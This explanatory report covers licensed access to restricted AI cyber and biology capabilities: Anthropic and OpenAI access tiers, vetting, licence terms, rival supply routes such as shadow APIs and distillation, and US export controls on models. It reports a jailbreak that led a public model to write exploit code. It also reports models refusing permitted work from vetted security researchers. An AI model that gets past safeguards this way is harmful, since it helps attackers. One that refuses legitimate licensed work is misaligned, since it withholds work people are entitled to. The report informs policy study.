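# Licensed access to restricted AI capabilities, and whether licensees keep to the sanctioned channel

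## What a licence to use restricted AI allows, and what competes with it

Licensed access to AI means that a developer or government supplies a capability only to users it has approved. Such a capability can usually help or harm by the same means. For example, a model that can find unknown flaws in a web browser is useful both to the people who maintain the browser and to people who want to break into it. The wording of a request rarely shows which of them is asking, so the supplier checks the person as well as the request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, do this for advanced cybersecurity work. The US government does something similar with the chips that train and run the largest models.

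A *restricted capability* is anything an AI model or computing system can do that a developer or the law keeps from the general public because of possible misuse. A *licensee* is a person or organisation that a developer or government has approved to use such a capability under stated conditions. An *excluded user* wants the same capability but has been refused or can't apply. The *sanctioned channel* is the supply route that the licence permits, such as a verified account with the developer. *Diversion* happens when licensed access, chips or computing power pass to someone the licence doesn't cover. This report uses "licence" somewhat loosely to include a company's approval, which is a matter of contract, whereas breaking the terms of an export licence can be a crime.

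### What a licence can cover

The simplest thing to license is a whole model. Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

A developer can also sell two versions of one model and require a licence only for the version with fewer safety blocks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it routed queries on some risky topics to a weaker model. A small group of approved organisations got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those blocks lifted. The current pair works the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports that the public version scores 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific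 research tasks and the licensed version 75.3%, and that the gap comes from tasks that trigger the public version's safeguards. This suggests that the licence adds almost nothing for most technical work and is useful mainly for the narrow range of requests that the public version blocks.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates how the requests a model will fulfil depend on the user's level of access. OpenAI asked its standard model to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The model refused, but the same model wrote the exploit under an approved account. When OpenAI then asked for a test of the exploit against a live server, the model refused even under the approved account. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a variant for a smaller group, carried out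 the test. OpenAI trained that variant mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than the standard model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the company's general direction as a move away from restricting what models do and towards verifying who can use them.

Chips are a more familiar kind of licensed good. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), US rules required a licence to ship advanced AI processors to about 40 countries even before the government tightened the rules in November 2026. The earlier rules also required a licence to ship the processors anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China, Macau or certain other restricted countries.

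Customers can rent computing power from chips in somebody else's data centre without possessing the chips, an arrangement lawyers call remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, had long advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the supplier ships nothing to the user. The November rule departs from that advice for large volumes of computing. As a result, National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can come to need authorisation if the owner starts renting them to a different type of customer.

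### Keeping the model or handing it over

How much control a supplier keeps under a licence depends heavily on whether the user gets hosted access or the model's weights. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers and the user sends requests to it. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer.

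*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes the controls a host keeps after release: monitoring use, capping the rate of requests, investigating abuse, updating the safeguards, revoking one user's access and withdrawing the model altogether. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. The safeguards trained into the copy can also be removed, and Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Other researchers removed the protections of a closed, hosted model through its provider's own customisation service, but a provider can notice this and shut the account.

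A data centre that rents out computing capacity can cut a customer off, as the provider of a hosted account can. A chip licence is closer to a release of weights, because once a server has shipped, the seller relies mostly on paperwork and inspections.

The host controls a licensee's account but not the output that has already left it. A licensee who has received a working exploit can email it to anyone, and revoking the licence afterwards does not retrieve it.

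### Which capabilities call for a licence

Licensing burdens mostly legitimate users, so a developer needs a reason to impose it on one capability and not another. Differential access, a June 2025 framework for models with cybersecurity skills, offers a way to decide. It is meant to put defenders ahead of attackers, so keeping a tool from the people who patch software counts as a harm to be weighed. A framework concerned only with misuse would treat withholding the tool as the safe choice.

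The framework has three approaches, which shade into one another as capabilities grow more dangerous:

- *Promote access* suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available, perhaps by publishing the weights, and may offer money or early access to get defenders to take them up.
- *Manage access* suits the middle range. The developer verifies identities and grades its permissions, so that the maker of a major operating system might get a model with minimal safeguards while a security start-up could write a test exploit but not plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary version.
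- *Deny by default* is for the highest-risk capabilities, such as a system that would give a poorly funded hacker the powers of a state. A handful of closely vetted and monitored users have access. An operator might even let no outsider touch the model, and run simulated attacks on their behalf instead.

To place a model, the developer first measures its skill on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The scale runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), and a model's overall score is its highest score in any area. The developer then accounts for how the model will differ in use, since safeguards can lower the level of the version on sale and customers can raise it again by retraining the model or attaching tools to it. Finally, the framework rates users on maturity (how secure they are and how ready to use the tool) and criticality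 (how much depends on them), so the same model may be open to a large cloud provider but closed to a small business.

The weak point is the first step. By the framework's own account, skill level is a stand-in for risk, and risk depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If a freely downloadable model is already as capable, withholding a capability deprives defenders and barely slows anyone else, so the framework tends to favour promoting access whatever the score. A sound decision to license can therefore become outdated when the alternatives improve, even if the licensed model hasn't changed. Withholding a capability for too long is also dangerous, because defenders without it may face attackers who have stolen or built a comparable model. The framework calls this an offensive overhang.

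### The rival sources

Six other sources can supply the same capability, or something near it.

- A shadow API is a third-party service that sells access to a named model without disclosing how it obtains that access (an API is the connection through which one program sends requests to another); Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers.
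- Stolen credentials let an outsider work through another person's account, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a brief news digest, mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys among the means of reaching Claude.
- Licensees can leak, by lending out a login, reselling capacity or passing on what the model produced.
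- Distillation copies a model from its outputs, by training a second model on the answers of the first; Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- Open-weight models are there for anyone to download, and many of the leading Chinese models are of this kind, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes.
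- Smuggled chips provide the computing power to train or run a model out of the supplier's sight, and Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports one dealer's arrest over servers that prosecutors say went through Malaysia and Singapore.

These alternatives vary widely in how well they substitute for a licence. Shadow APIs, stolen credentials and leaks can all provide access through the developer's own model, so the developer can in principle find the account and close it. They also don't necessarily provide the restricted capabilities. A shadow API that uses ordinary accounts can offer at best the ordinary model, including its refusals, and would need a licensee's account to sell the access a licensee has.

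The host cannot control distilled copies or open-weight models, but these are different models and may be worse. They appeal to buyers whom the official product refuses because they may lack its safeguards. Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Downloading an open-weight model is also ordinarily lawful, which sets it apart from the other five, so it competes with the sanctioned channel without being unauthorised supply. Smuggled chips are useful only to buyers who have a model to run on them or the skill to train one.

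The sources also supply each other. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes Chinese developers collecting model outputs through proxies known as "transfer stations" and through premium subscriptions shared by whole teams. Tom's Hardware adds that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of conversations from legitimate accounts. A leak can therefore supply training data for a new model, which is free to everyone if its developer publishes the weights.

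### Two ways of keeping to the channel

Keeping to the sanctioned channel can mean that a licensee gets the capability from nowhere else, or that it lets nobody else have what it gets. A licensee can easily do one without the other. A security firm might share its licensed account with nobody but also run an open-weight model for jobs that the licensed model refuses or that the firm would rather the developer didn't log. Another firm might get the capability only from the developer but let its clients use the account.

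Licence terms mainly address the second kind of conduct, diversion. By default, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* covers security work on the licensee's own systems and bug bounty research (finding and reporting flaws in other organisations' software for a reward) that the licensee does independently. It does not cover work for clients, and serving customers without separate approval is grounds for removal. Chip licences can also restrict who receives models trained on the chips. Where the buyer rents out computing power, the conditions listed in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* include a check that these models will not go to undisclosed users without permission. Buying elsewhere is often not a breach, at least when the other source is lawful, so it reflects users' preferences rather than their compliance. It still matters to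 whoever runs the regime, because the host cannot see work that moves to another source.

### Why licensees and excluded users face different choices

Suppose two professional website security testers each need a working exploit for the React flaw, to check that a client's repair has held. One works at a firm that OpenAI has approved, so she can request the code and have it in minutes. An open-weight model might give her more privacy and a shadow API might be cheaper, but either would have to be better than the product she already has, and her firm could lose its approval if she breached her terms. OpenAI rejected the other tester's application, and the official model refuses his request. He can write the exploit himself, use an open-weight model, look for unauthorised supply or give up the job. He has no licence to lose, and if he uses a shadow API, this isn't a case of a licensee leaving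 the sanctioned channel.

The second tester need not be malicious. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the software developer Simon Willison wrote of the bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners". People can also gain or lose access. Some organisations lost Mythos 5 for a time in 2026 under US export controls and regained it when the government approved.

Much of the evidence on unauthorised supply concerns people in the second tester's position. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 of 92 research projects that used language models through an API called at least one shadow service. That share is high, but most of the authors they traced worked in places such as China, where the official services are restricted, and the models were ordinary commercial ones. The finding is good evidence that people who can't buy a model officially will find someone else to sell it to them,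 but it is compatible with every approved cybersecurity licensee following the rules. Price complicates the finding a little, since some of these researchers may have been able to buy officially but balked at the cost. The smuggling case has the same limit. Shipping those servers to Malaysia or Singapore required no licence at the time, and the dealer allegedly used false destinations to supply buyers in China who would have needed one.

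Good conduct among licensees doesn't show how everyone else would behave. Developers choose their first licensees partly because those organisations seem unlikely to misuse the capability or pass it on, and a company like Apple or Microsoft has a reputation to protect and little need to buy access from a reseller. Compliance by such firms would show that the selection worked for them. It would be much weaker evidence of what thousands of smaller firms would do with the same licence, and hardly any evidence of what people without a licence will do.

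## How developers vet users and set licence terms

Anthropic itself picked the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. It now also takes applications through its Cyber Verification Program, which began in April 2026 with a single level of access. Since October the programme has had three *access tiers*, each with its own entry checks, permitted uses and security conditions. OpenAI launched a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak.

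Both companies had to decide which capabilities to unlock, who may apply, what proof to ask for, what conditions to attach and whether licensees may use the models to serve customers. Applicants encounter these decisions in roughly that order. One hypothetical applicant is Larkfield, a penetration-testing firm with nine testers. Its clients pay it to break into their systems and explain how it got in, so nearly everything it would ask a model to do looks like an attack.

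### What to unlock

Anthropic offers three tiers of access, based on the kind of work a customer does. All three include the same recent Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but they differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
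| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

No tier permits extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data or denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working). The safeguards on other subjects, such as biology, also stay in place. Larkfield writes exploits, so it needs Red Team Access.

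Anthropic directs most operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to Defense Access. The top tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems like power grids and interbank payment systems by attacking them with permission. Applicants for this tier have to describe what they can't do with Red Team Access.

OpenAI lifts safeguards for licensees and also gives them access to different models. Separate software can block a request, or the model itself can refuse because of its training. When OpenAI introduced its current tiers in August, Daybreak Blue removed the software screening from GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red added access to GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks.

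OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completes requests for advanced work, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits together. The public version of Sol completed 1.5% of them and the Blue version 2.0%. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. Removing the screening therefore made almost no difference to these requests, because the model still declined them. Blue can still be useful for defensive work, which is what OpenAI intends it for, since the test consisted of requests at the offensive end. But Larkfield would get little from it for its main business.

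Red access doesn't give better results on every task. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber scored below Sol on a test of finding and writing up flaws, and OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol with Blue access also did best on a hard exploit-writing benchmark under its standard limit of 300 turns. A firm that moves up a tier mainly gains permission to do more, along with a model that is somewhat better in the areas OpenAI trained it for.

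By late November OpenAI was relaxing the safeguards on GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol only for Red customers. Blue customers who want fewer refusals have to use an older model, such as GPT‑6 Sol. OpenAI also requires separate approval for its newest cybersecurity model, GPT‑6 Cyber, even from organisations that already have Red, so Daybreak has three tiers in practice.

### Who may apply

Anthropic accepts individuals, such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, only for Defense Access, and they need a paid plan. OpenAI similarly lets adults apply for Blue as individuals but reserves Red for businesses, with exceptions for a few individuals. One likely reason is that the higher tiers depend on controls that only an organisation can offer, such as background checks on staff. As a result, skilled people who work alone, such as a bug bounty hunter who writes exploits every week, can't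 apply for the tier that covers exploit writing.

An organisation can fail vetting for reasons that have little to do with its conduct. In October Anthropic published a list of the factors it considers, including the applicant's line of business, whether its identity can be confirmed, the legal environment, the risk of diversion and the risk that the applicant could be forced to hand over access. Anthropic might therefore turn down a careful firm in a country where the government can demand access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capability on or repurpose it.

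OpenAI has a separate track for governments, and its contract appears in English in the Telugu version of OpenAI's application form for businesses. The terms allow only defensive work, and contractors may use their access only for government work that OpenAI has approved. Anthropic lets government red teams (groups that imitate attackers to test their own side's defences) apply for Red Team Access.

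Anthropic was late to open applications for its strongest models. Project Glasswing started in April with about 50 partners, mostly American companies. According to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from around the world in early June. That brought the total to about 200. When Anthropic created the three tiers in October, it moved the Glasswing members into Specialized Access without requiring new approval for the current models. New applicants to that tier go through an in-depth review in which the US government takes part.

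### What proof to ask for

A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the service for. Anthropic first checks identity. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and an organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. For Defense Access, Anthropic mostly asks for these details and a description of the applicant's security work.

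Larkfield has to do more. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with any one of these, in its own name:

- authority to issue the official CVE numbers that identify published software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams
- recent credit for discovering a flaw that has a CVE number
- a testing accreditation such as CREST.

Larkfield has none of them, so it has to take the route for smaller firms. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and at least two testers with recognised certificates in offensive security. It also needs a client reference, statement of work or test report from the past 12 months, redacted where necessary. An in-house team at a large company takes a different route, with evidence of the company's security programme, such as a current audit certificate or a paid bug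 bounty scheme that has run for a year, and of the team's own skill.

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Requiring a firm's registration to be at least a year old also makes a front company slower to set up. But this requirement excludes honest new firms too, unless they earn an accreditation or get credit for finding a flaw.

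These documents are good evidence that an applicant does the work it describes, but much weaker evidence that it will behave well afterwards. For example, a certificate in exploit writing shows that someone can write exploits, but not whether they will misuse them. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and that it relies on them in combination with its other safeguards.

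Larkfield must also attest to a list of security measures. Its staff must sign in from company accounts on devices the firm controls, using a phishing-resistant login method. The firm must run background checks and restrict what its machines can connect to. Specialized Access also requires company-wide single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

OpenAI checks businesses in a similar way. An applicant fills in a form and then gets an email from Persona, an identity-verification company, asking for proof of the business's identity. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a further internal review of eligibility and suitability before the company decides on access to Blue, Red or both.

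For individual users, OpenAI concentrates on account security. It requires at least one physical security key, a small device needed to sign in, and gave existing users until 1 October to get one. The required settings also disable passwords and email recovery. This makes a stolen password useless, but a researcher who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently, which is a real burden on people with no IT department.

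### What conditions to attach

Suppose Anthropic approves Larkfield. Approval doesn't switch the access on, so one of the firm's two administrators opens the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for customers who connect their own software to its models. There the administrator sets up a workspace, a section of the account with its own members and settings. Anthropic doesn't allow the special access in the default workspace, presumably so that nobody gets it by accident.

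The administrator adds the nine testers. Administrators also count towards the limit, so Larkfield is using 11 of its 75 seats. It can add people later without reapplying, but only from the team it named in its application. If an organisation exceeds its limit, Anthropic suspends the access in all its workspaces until the number comes down. The cap limits how many logins someone could steal or lend out, but 75 is more than a firm of Larkfield's size needs and would restrict only a large consultancy.

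The rules on API keys deal with theft more directly. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password, and anyone who copies it can use it. Defense Access customers can currently use keys that expire within seven days, along with any form of multi-factor login (a password plus a second proof, such as a code). From 15 December 2026 they will need a phishing-resistant login method, and API keys will no longer work for this access.

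Anthropic recommends a replacement called workload identity federation, in which the customer's identity system confirms each program's identity. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the program then receives a token that expires in minutes. A thief can therefore use a leaked token for only minutes, rather than the up to a week that a seven-day key allows.

The instructions for Larkfield's tier are confusing. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to attest that they replace API keys every seven days, but its Console setup steps require API keys to be turned off in Red Team workspaces. The seven-day rule may be meant for keys elsewhere in the organisation. Larkfield would be safest planning to use no API keys.

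Anthropic normally requires licensees to let it keep session data so that it can look for misuse. Security firms have good reason to dislike this, since their conversations with the model describe unpatched vulnerabilities. The one exemption is for organisations that already have permission to use Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models without data retention. They can also work without it under the Cyber Verification Program, but only for internal work.

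Anthropic is also preparing an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for eligible organisations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes this as storing the data in cloud infrastructure that only the customer controls. Until it is ready, customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service can join the programme only if they have the exemption, because Bedrock doesn't yet let Anthropic's staff review requests that the automated systems flag. Exempt customers therefore get the same capability with less of a record to examine if something goes wrong.

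Daybreak has similar controls, some of them stricter. An administrator must turn on access for particular people or projects, and anyone using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through a ChatGPT login must also turn it on themselves before making a request. Red customers must use a single company-wide login. For GPT‑6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests by default only from network addresses the customer has listed in advance, so a stolen key is of little use elsewhere. OpenAI suggests that customers test their setup by asking the model for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, to be run only on their own machine.

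Developers use contracts to cover misuse that their software can't prevent. OpenAI's published Trusted Access for Cyber terms make the customer responsible for everything that happens through its approved accounts and keys. The customer may not share these with third parties, may not share or sell the capability without written consent, and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised use. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its discretion and without a refund. If the customer's access is used in breach of the terms and someone else makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual cap on its liability doesn't apply. This clause doesn't bind a government body that is legally forbidden to agree to it.

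The Console largely enforces some of these conditions by counting seats and keeping a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements. For others, Anthropic relies on the licensee's word. The Console shows whether Larkfield has turned off its keys, for example, but not whether it ran background checks on its testers.

### Whether licensees may serve customers

At this point Larkfield's licence lets it use the model to attack its own website but not its clients' websites, even though attacking those is its whole business. In every tier, the ordinary approval covers only what Anthropic calls *internal use*. Client work needs a second approval, and a licensee must get one for each service or product.

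Anthropic separates such offerings by how close the customer gets to the model:

- In a *managed service*, the licensee's staff operate the model and check the results. The customer receives only the finished work and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Applications are open.
- In a *constrained product*, customers use something the licensee built, such as a code scanner, but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic began accepting these applications after October, for Defense Access only and with data retention on.
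- An *unconstrained product* is anything else that customers use, such as a tool that lets them prompt the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for these.

The distinctions make sense as a guard against diversion. If a client could type its own requests into Larkfield's tool, it would have the restricted capability without anyone checking who it was, and Larkfield would be a reseller. With a managed service, the client learns what is wrong with its own systems, which it would also learn from a tester working by hand.

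Larkfield registers its penetration tests as a managed service. It explains who operates the model and what clients receive, gives a security contact and names a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. If Anthropic agrees, Larkfield's nine testers can start using the model on client work, provided each client has authorised the test.

OpenAI is even stricter with Daybreak, which customers may use only for their own internal security work. Companies that want to serve others go through a separate partner programme. As with Anthropic's closely similar options, partners can build approved capabilities into a product with limited functions or provide a managed service in which their own trained staff operate the model. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reports that direct access to the model stays with the partners. Companies can express interest,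 but OpenAI chooses which ones to talk to and doesn't promise admission or a timetable.

### The equivalent programmes for biology

Both developers also restrict biology capabilities, and OpenAI is further along in licensing them. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a tier through which vetted organisations can use ordinary models for legitimate work in the life sciences. Applicants supply information about themselves and what they plan to do. Through the related *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services after considering their biosafety and security controls.

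OpenAI's most capable biology model, GPT‑Rosalind, has a separate licence. It is available to approved organisations with a business agreement, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* lists Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute among the organisations the company is working with. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate route for academic laboratories at US universities. OpenAI's *Request access* describes a limited release for eligible institutions, and one criterion is that the applicant does legitimate scientific research. These programmes are for organisations and laboratories, so a biologist working alone has no equivalent of Daybreak Blue.

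Anthropic has been slower to widen access. Its public Fable 5 model redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic accepted that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It promised trusted access as the remedy. By late August, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic was setting up a programme for Mythos-class models with the US government and had begun enrolling participants. When it released Fable 5.1, it said the programme was in place and that it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon.

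For much of 2026, a working virologist who wanted Anthropic's best model was worse off than Larkfield, which could at least apply. The virologist had to wait for an application process to exist. Anthropic's reason was that the same knowledge could help someone cause serious harm. That is a good reason for strict checks, but it does less to justify having no general way for professionals to apply.

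### The complaints, and the developers' reasons

Security professionals have complained about the wait, the work that models still refuse and the power these arrangements give developers.

In AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher describes being blocked by Claude one morning in the spring and getting approval the same afternoon. Since October, Anthropic's target for answering applicants has fallen from seven business days to two days for Defense Access, but risen to two weeks for Red Team Access. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Larkfield will therefore have to wait at least three weeks, including the second approval, before it can use the model for a paying client.

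The delay is fairly well justified, because a reviewer has to read a test report or check a register by hand, and a fraudulent applicant that gets through can keep any exploits it obtains. In the meantime, Anthropic grants a lower tier to applicants who qualify for it. This helps a team that mostly defends and sometimes attacks more than it helps Larkfield. A small firm can lose a contract in three weeks to a competitor that already has access.

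Refusals are the more persistent problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders meet high refusal rates across the leading models. In the blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), one defender describes running into Claude's new safeguards in April while using it for security research. Licensed users face refusals too. Anthropic warns approved users that their permitted work may still be blocked while it refines its safeguards, and security researchers complained to OpenAI of persistent refusals from GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a model made for them.

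In its launch announcement for the scheme, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI supported its position with the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it. Vetting makes the user's intent much clearer but can't fully establish it, because an approved tester may still lack permission for a particular target, or someone else may be using the tester's account. Some refusals of licensed users are therefore reasonable, particularly when the request involves a live system.

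Unnecessary blocking seems to be falling, but the rise in completed requests from 57.3% to 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own test. Anthropic reported that its safeguards for Fable 5.1 wrongly block 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests than before, partly because it now lets the public model look for software flaws. The figure therefore doesn't show how much better the safeguards have become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Users face fewer wrongful blocks either way, and the policy change means that some people who needed a licence in the summer no longer do.

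The complaint about power is harder to answer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models, which the developers control. The first participants OpenAI announced are consistent with that complaint. Of the 17 companies in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), eight were banks or investment firms, and most of the others were large technology or security companies. Approval has also become something to advertise. Lagonsin's *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026) reported the security company's admission to Anthropic's programme as business news.

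Beginning with such companies made sense, because much depends on a large bank's systems and a large bank can usually keep a dangerous tool secure. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to defensive work, with early grants to smaller specialists such as Socket, Semgrep and Trail of Bits. It says that no purchase or contract can guarantee access to Daybreak. Anthropic's programme was free to join in mid-2026, according to the company's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Red Team Access has a published list of the evidence required, so a firm like Larkfield can now see what it needs and obtain it. This is a clear improvement on Glasswing, which offered outsiders no such list.

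The early choices still matter, because the roughly 200 Glasswing members went into the top tier without a new review, while their competitors have to apply under stricter rules and with no target date for an answer. OpenAI has a further conflict of interest, because it sells its own security tools under the Daybreak name and also decides which security companies may build on its models. Nothing in the published terms suggests that it has used this position to hold a competitor back. But the terms allow it to consider an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is vague enough to justify almost any decision. Allowing appeals to someone outside the company would partly address the complaint. Currently, an applicant that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides on the new application.

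## How the US government has licensed access to models

The US government can overrule a developer's approval of a customer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use its two newest models without a government licence. The US had never before enforced export law against the use of an AI model. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department let a list of approved organisations use the stronger model, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. The government still helps to choose some of Anthropic's customers.

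### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round some of Fable's safety blocks (a "jailbreak"). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbreak led Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

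The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's account, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model and the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence as verbal and the jailbreak as a narrow one that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic may have refused because it found the evidence thin.

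Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on a Friday. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg, quotes its main requirement: Anthropic had to apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring the models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and had no end date, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic was to apply through the online portal that exporters use for other licences.

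Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. In it, BIS, Commerce's export-control office, privately tells one company that certain exports now need a licence, with immediate effect. BIS usually controls a product by publishing a rule that binds every company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers, often before publishing a broader rule.

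"Is informed" letters can be issued quickly partly because the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, don't have to approve them. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to.

That speed is useful when, for example, a chipmaker is about to ship processors to a Chinese military laboratory. The chipmaker knows who the buyer is and can cancel the order. The Anthropic letter used the same procedure but covered almost everyone who isn't American.

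### Whether using a model is an export

At first, outsiders had to guess at the letter's legal basis. Just Security's early analysis pointed to Commerce's powers over weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and it turned out to cite two other provisions, which both Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identify:

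- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

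Officials briefly explained in the letter that they feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Neither provision fits the order well. The first covers a defined set of countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians. Under the second, the Act requires Commerce to complete interagency and public-notice steps before it identifies an emerging technology. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had taken these steps and, if not, what entitled it to skip them.

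A more basic problem is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone uses Claude. For users inside the United States, the government's case depends on the *deemed export* rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Suppose an engineer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a Canadian colleague on a work visa. Legally, the engineer has exported the blueprints to Canada, even though they never left the room. If the colleague had a green card, there would be no export, because the rule doesn't treat permanent residents as foreign persons.

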